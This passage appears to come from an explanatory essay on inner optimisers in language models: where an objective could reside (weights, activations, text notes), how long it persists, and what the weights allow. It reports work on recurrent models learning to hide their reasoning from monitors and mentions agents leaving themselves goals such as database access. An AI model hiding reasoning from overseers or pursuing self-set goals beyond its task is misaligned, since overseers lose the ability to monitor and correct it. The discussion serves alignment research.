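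### Where the program would come from

An inner program whose objective is in the weights comes from training, which selects weights by their results over many episodes. Hubinger argued on AXRP that training might well favour search, because search is a fairly simple procedure that handles new situations well.

Training does not choose hidden states or notes as directly as it chooses weights. An objective in the activations forms anew in each episode, based on what the network observes. Text can come from a developer, a user, an attacker who plants instructions on a web page, or the model itself. An agent with a large task may write itself a list of smaller goals, such as getting access to a database, and another copy of the agent may find the list after the task is over.

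The surrounding software could still select among such texts by keeping the notes that led to success and deleting the others. The surviving notes would then be ones that work, whatever their content. Christiano raises a similar possibility for large groups of people, where the ideas that spread best might form systems with beliefs of their own. This is speculative, but this kind of process troubled him most because it could produce programs that work without anyone having a reason for them.

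Training can also affect the notes indirectly. If a model earns more reward when it writes down a certain goal, training will change the weights so that the model writes it more often. This tendency is then stored in the weights, where researchers have some chance of finding it, even though the goal affects the model's behaviour only when the model reads it back.

The program must also last long enough to matter. Activations normally disappear when a conversation ends, and in Qwen's recurrent layers they may fade much sooner. At a constant gate of 0.9, a stored value shrinks to about half a per cent of its size in 50 tokens. An unmodified Qwen3.5 does not keep exact values in these layers, according to Agrawal, so they would be a poor place for a long program. However, software can preserve the state. Tom's Hardware reports that Agrawal gave Qwenputer a file system in its recurrent memory,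 with room for 512 files, which survive if the user saves the state at the end of the conversation.

Text lasts more easily, since a note in a memory file stays there until someone deletes it. Any model with access to the file can read the note, and so can a person, which makes text the easiest of the three places to monitor. This advantage holds only while the important steps are in the text. Agrawal's follow-up describes how models with recurrent layers can learn to hide their reasoning in the recurrent state.

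### Optimisation without a separate module

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that trained networks are unlikely to contain an optimiser as a distinct part, with its own code and an objective that a researcher could read off. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second for each move, who cannot work through a tree of possible moves and relies instead on habits shaped by years of slower analysis. According to the post, networks probably use a similar mixture of rules of thumb, with only a few steps that resemble search.

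The main reason is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A network that used each layer for one step of a search would probably do worse than one that used its layers for good rules of thumb. A repeated procedure would also need a separate copy in every layer. On this view, a language model would use different circuits to play chess and Go, although one search method could handle both games.

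The evidence is mixed. A commenter on the post pointed to an experiment in which a transformer learned from examples in its context about as well as a small network does after 5,000 steps of gradient descent. A few rules of thumb seem unlikely to match that. The argument also depends on the architecture. The post says that more recurrence would mean rethinking it, and looped transformers have that recurrence.

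The definition is also hard to apply, because a loose reading of "search" covers almost everything. LM²'s inner model makes 2,016 comparisons to find the highest-scoring of 64 characters. Technically it is choosing the option that does best on an explicit score, but it has no plans that would cause concern. The post therefore suggests looking for the ability to plan over long periods, and predicts that this ability will improve gradually rather than appear all at once.

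If the post is right, part of the worry becomes less plausible, because a stack of interpreters needs exact steps repeated many times, and a single pass through many overlapping rules of thumb is poorly suited to that. But it also becomes harder to read an objective from the weights. Even when a network's objective comes from its weights, it may be spread over thousands of rules that agree only roughly, with no pair of numbers like the −1 and 0 in the delivery network.

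The post also makes text seem more important, because a plan with more steps than one pass allows has to continue outside that pass. The post names scratchpads, databases and other external memory as places where models could continue such plans. Long-term planning, the kind of optimisation that matters most for safety, is therefore also the kind most likely to depend on something outside the weights.

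### Which programs the weights allow

Researchers who can't find an objective in the weights may still be able to learn which objectives the network could pursue. LM²'s added layers can run only one program, so no prompt could make them plan a delivery. An engineer can prove from the weights that each new character depends only on the last 16 characters, eight lookups in a small memory, and a position counter that goes up to 127. At the other extreme, the weights of QwenPU's processor rule out little except programs too big for its memory.

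An ordinary language model is somewhere in between. It can follow a wide range of instructions, but follows some less readily than others, as DeepSeek-Qwen's trouble with a redefined + showed. A tendency to refuse harmful requests might work the same way, making a model bad at carrying out harmful plans no matter who wrote them. Researchers could look for such tendencies in the weights, then check them by measuring how much text it takes to make the model pursue a given goal.

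The weights also affect when a program starts. In LM², outside software uses the host model to check whether each message is a request for a story, and passes the message to the inner model if the host favours "yes". In a test with 60 messages, the host recognised all 30 story requests but misclassified 4 of the 30 other messages as story requests, including one about the history of the Eiffel Tower. Nobody could have predicted these errors by studying only the inner model's layers, because they occurred in the host.

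A tendency in the weights can restrain only the programs that run through those weights. While LM² writes a story, a signal from the added layers cancels the output of the host's own layers. If the host had learned to refuse certain kinds of story, its refusal would have no effect once the inner model started. A researcher could discover this from the weights, because the signal is part of the network. In Qwenputer, separate software keeps the processor's tokens away from Qwen's layers, so the researcher would have to read that software as well.
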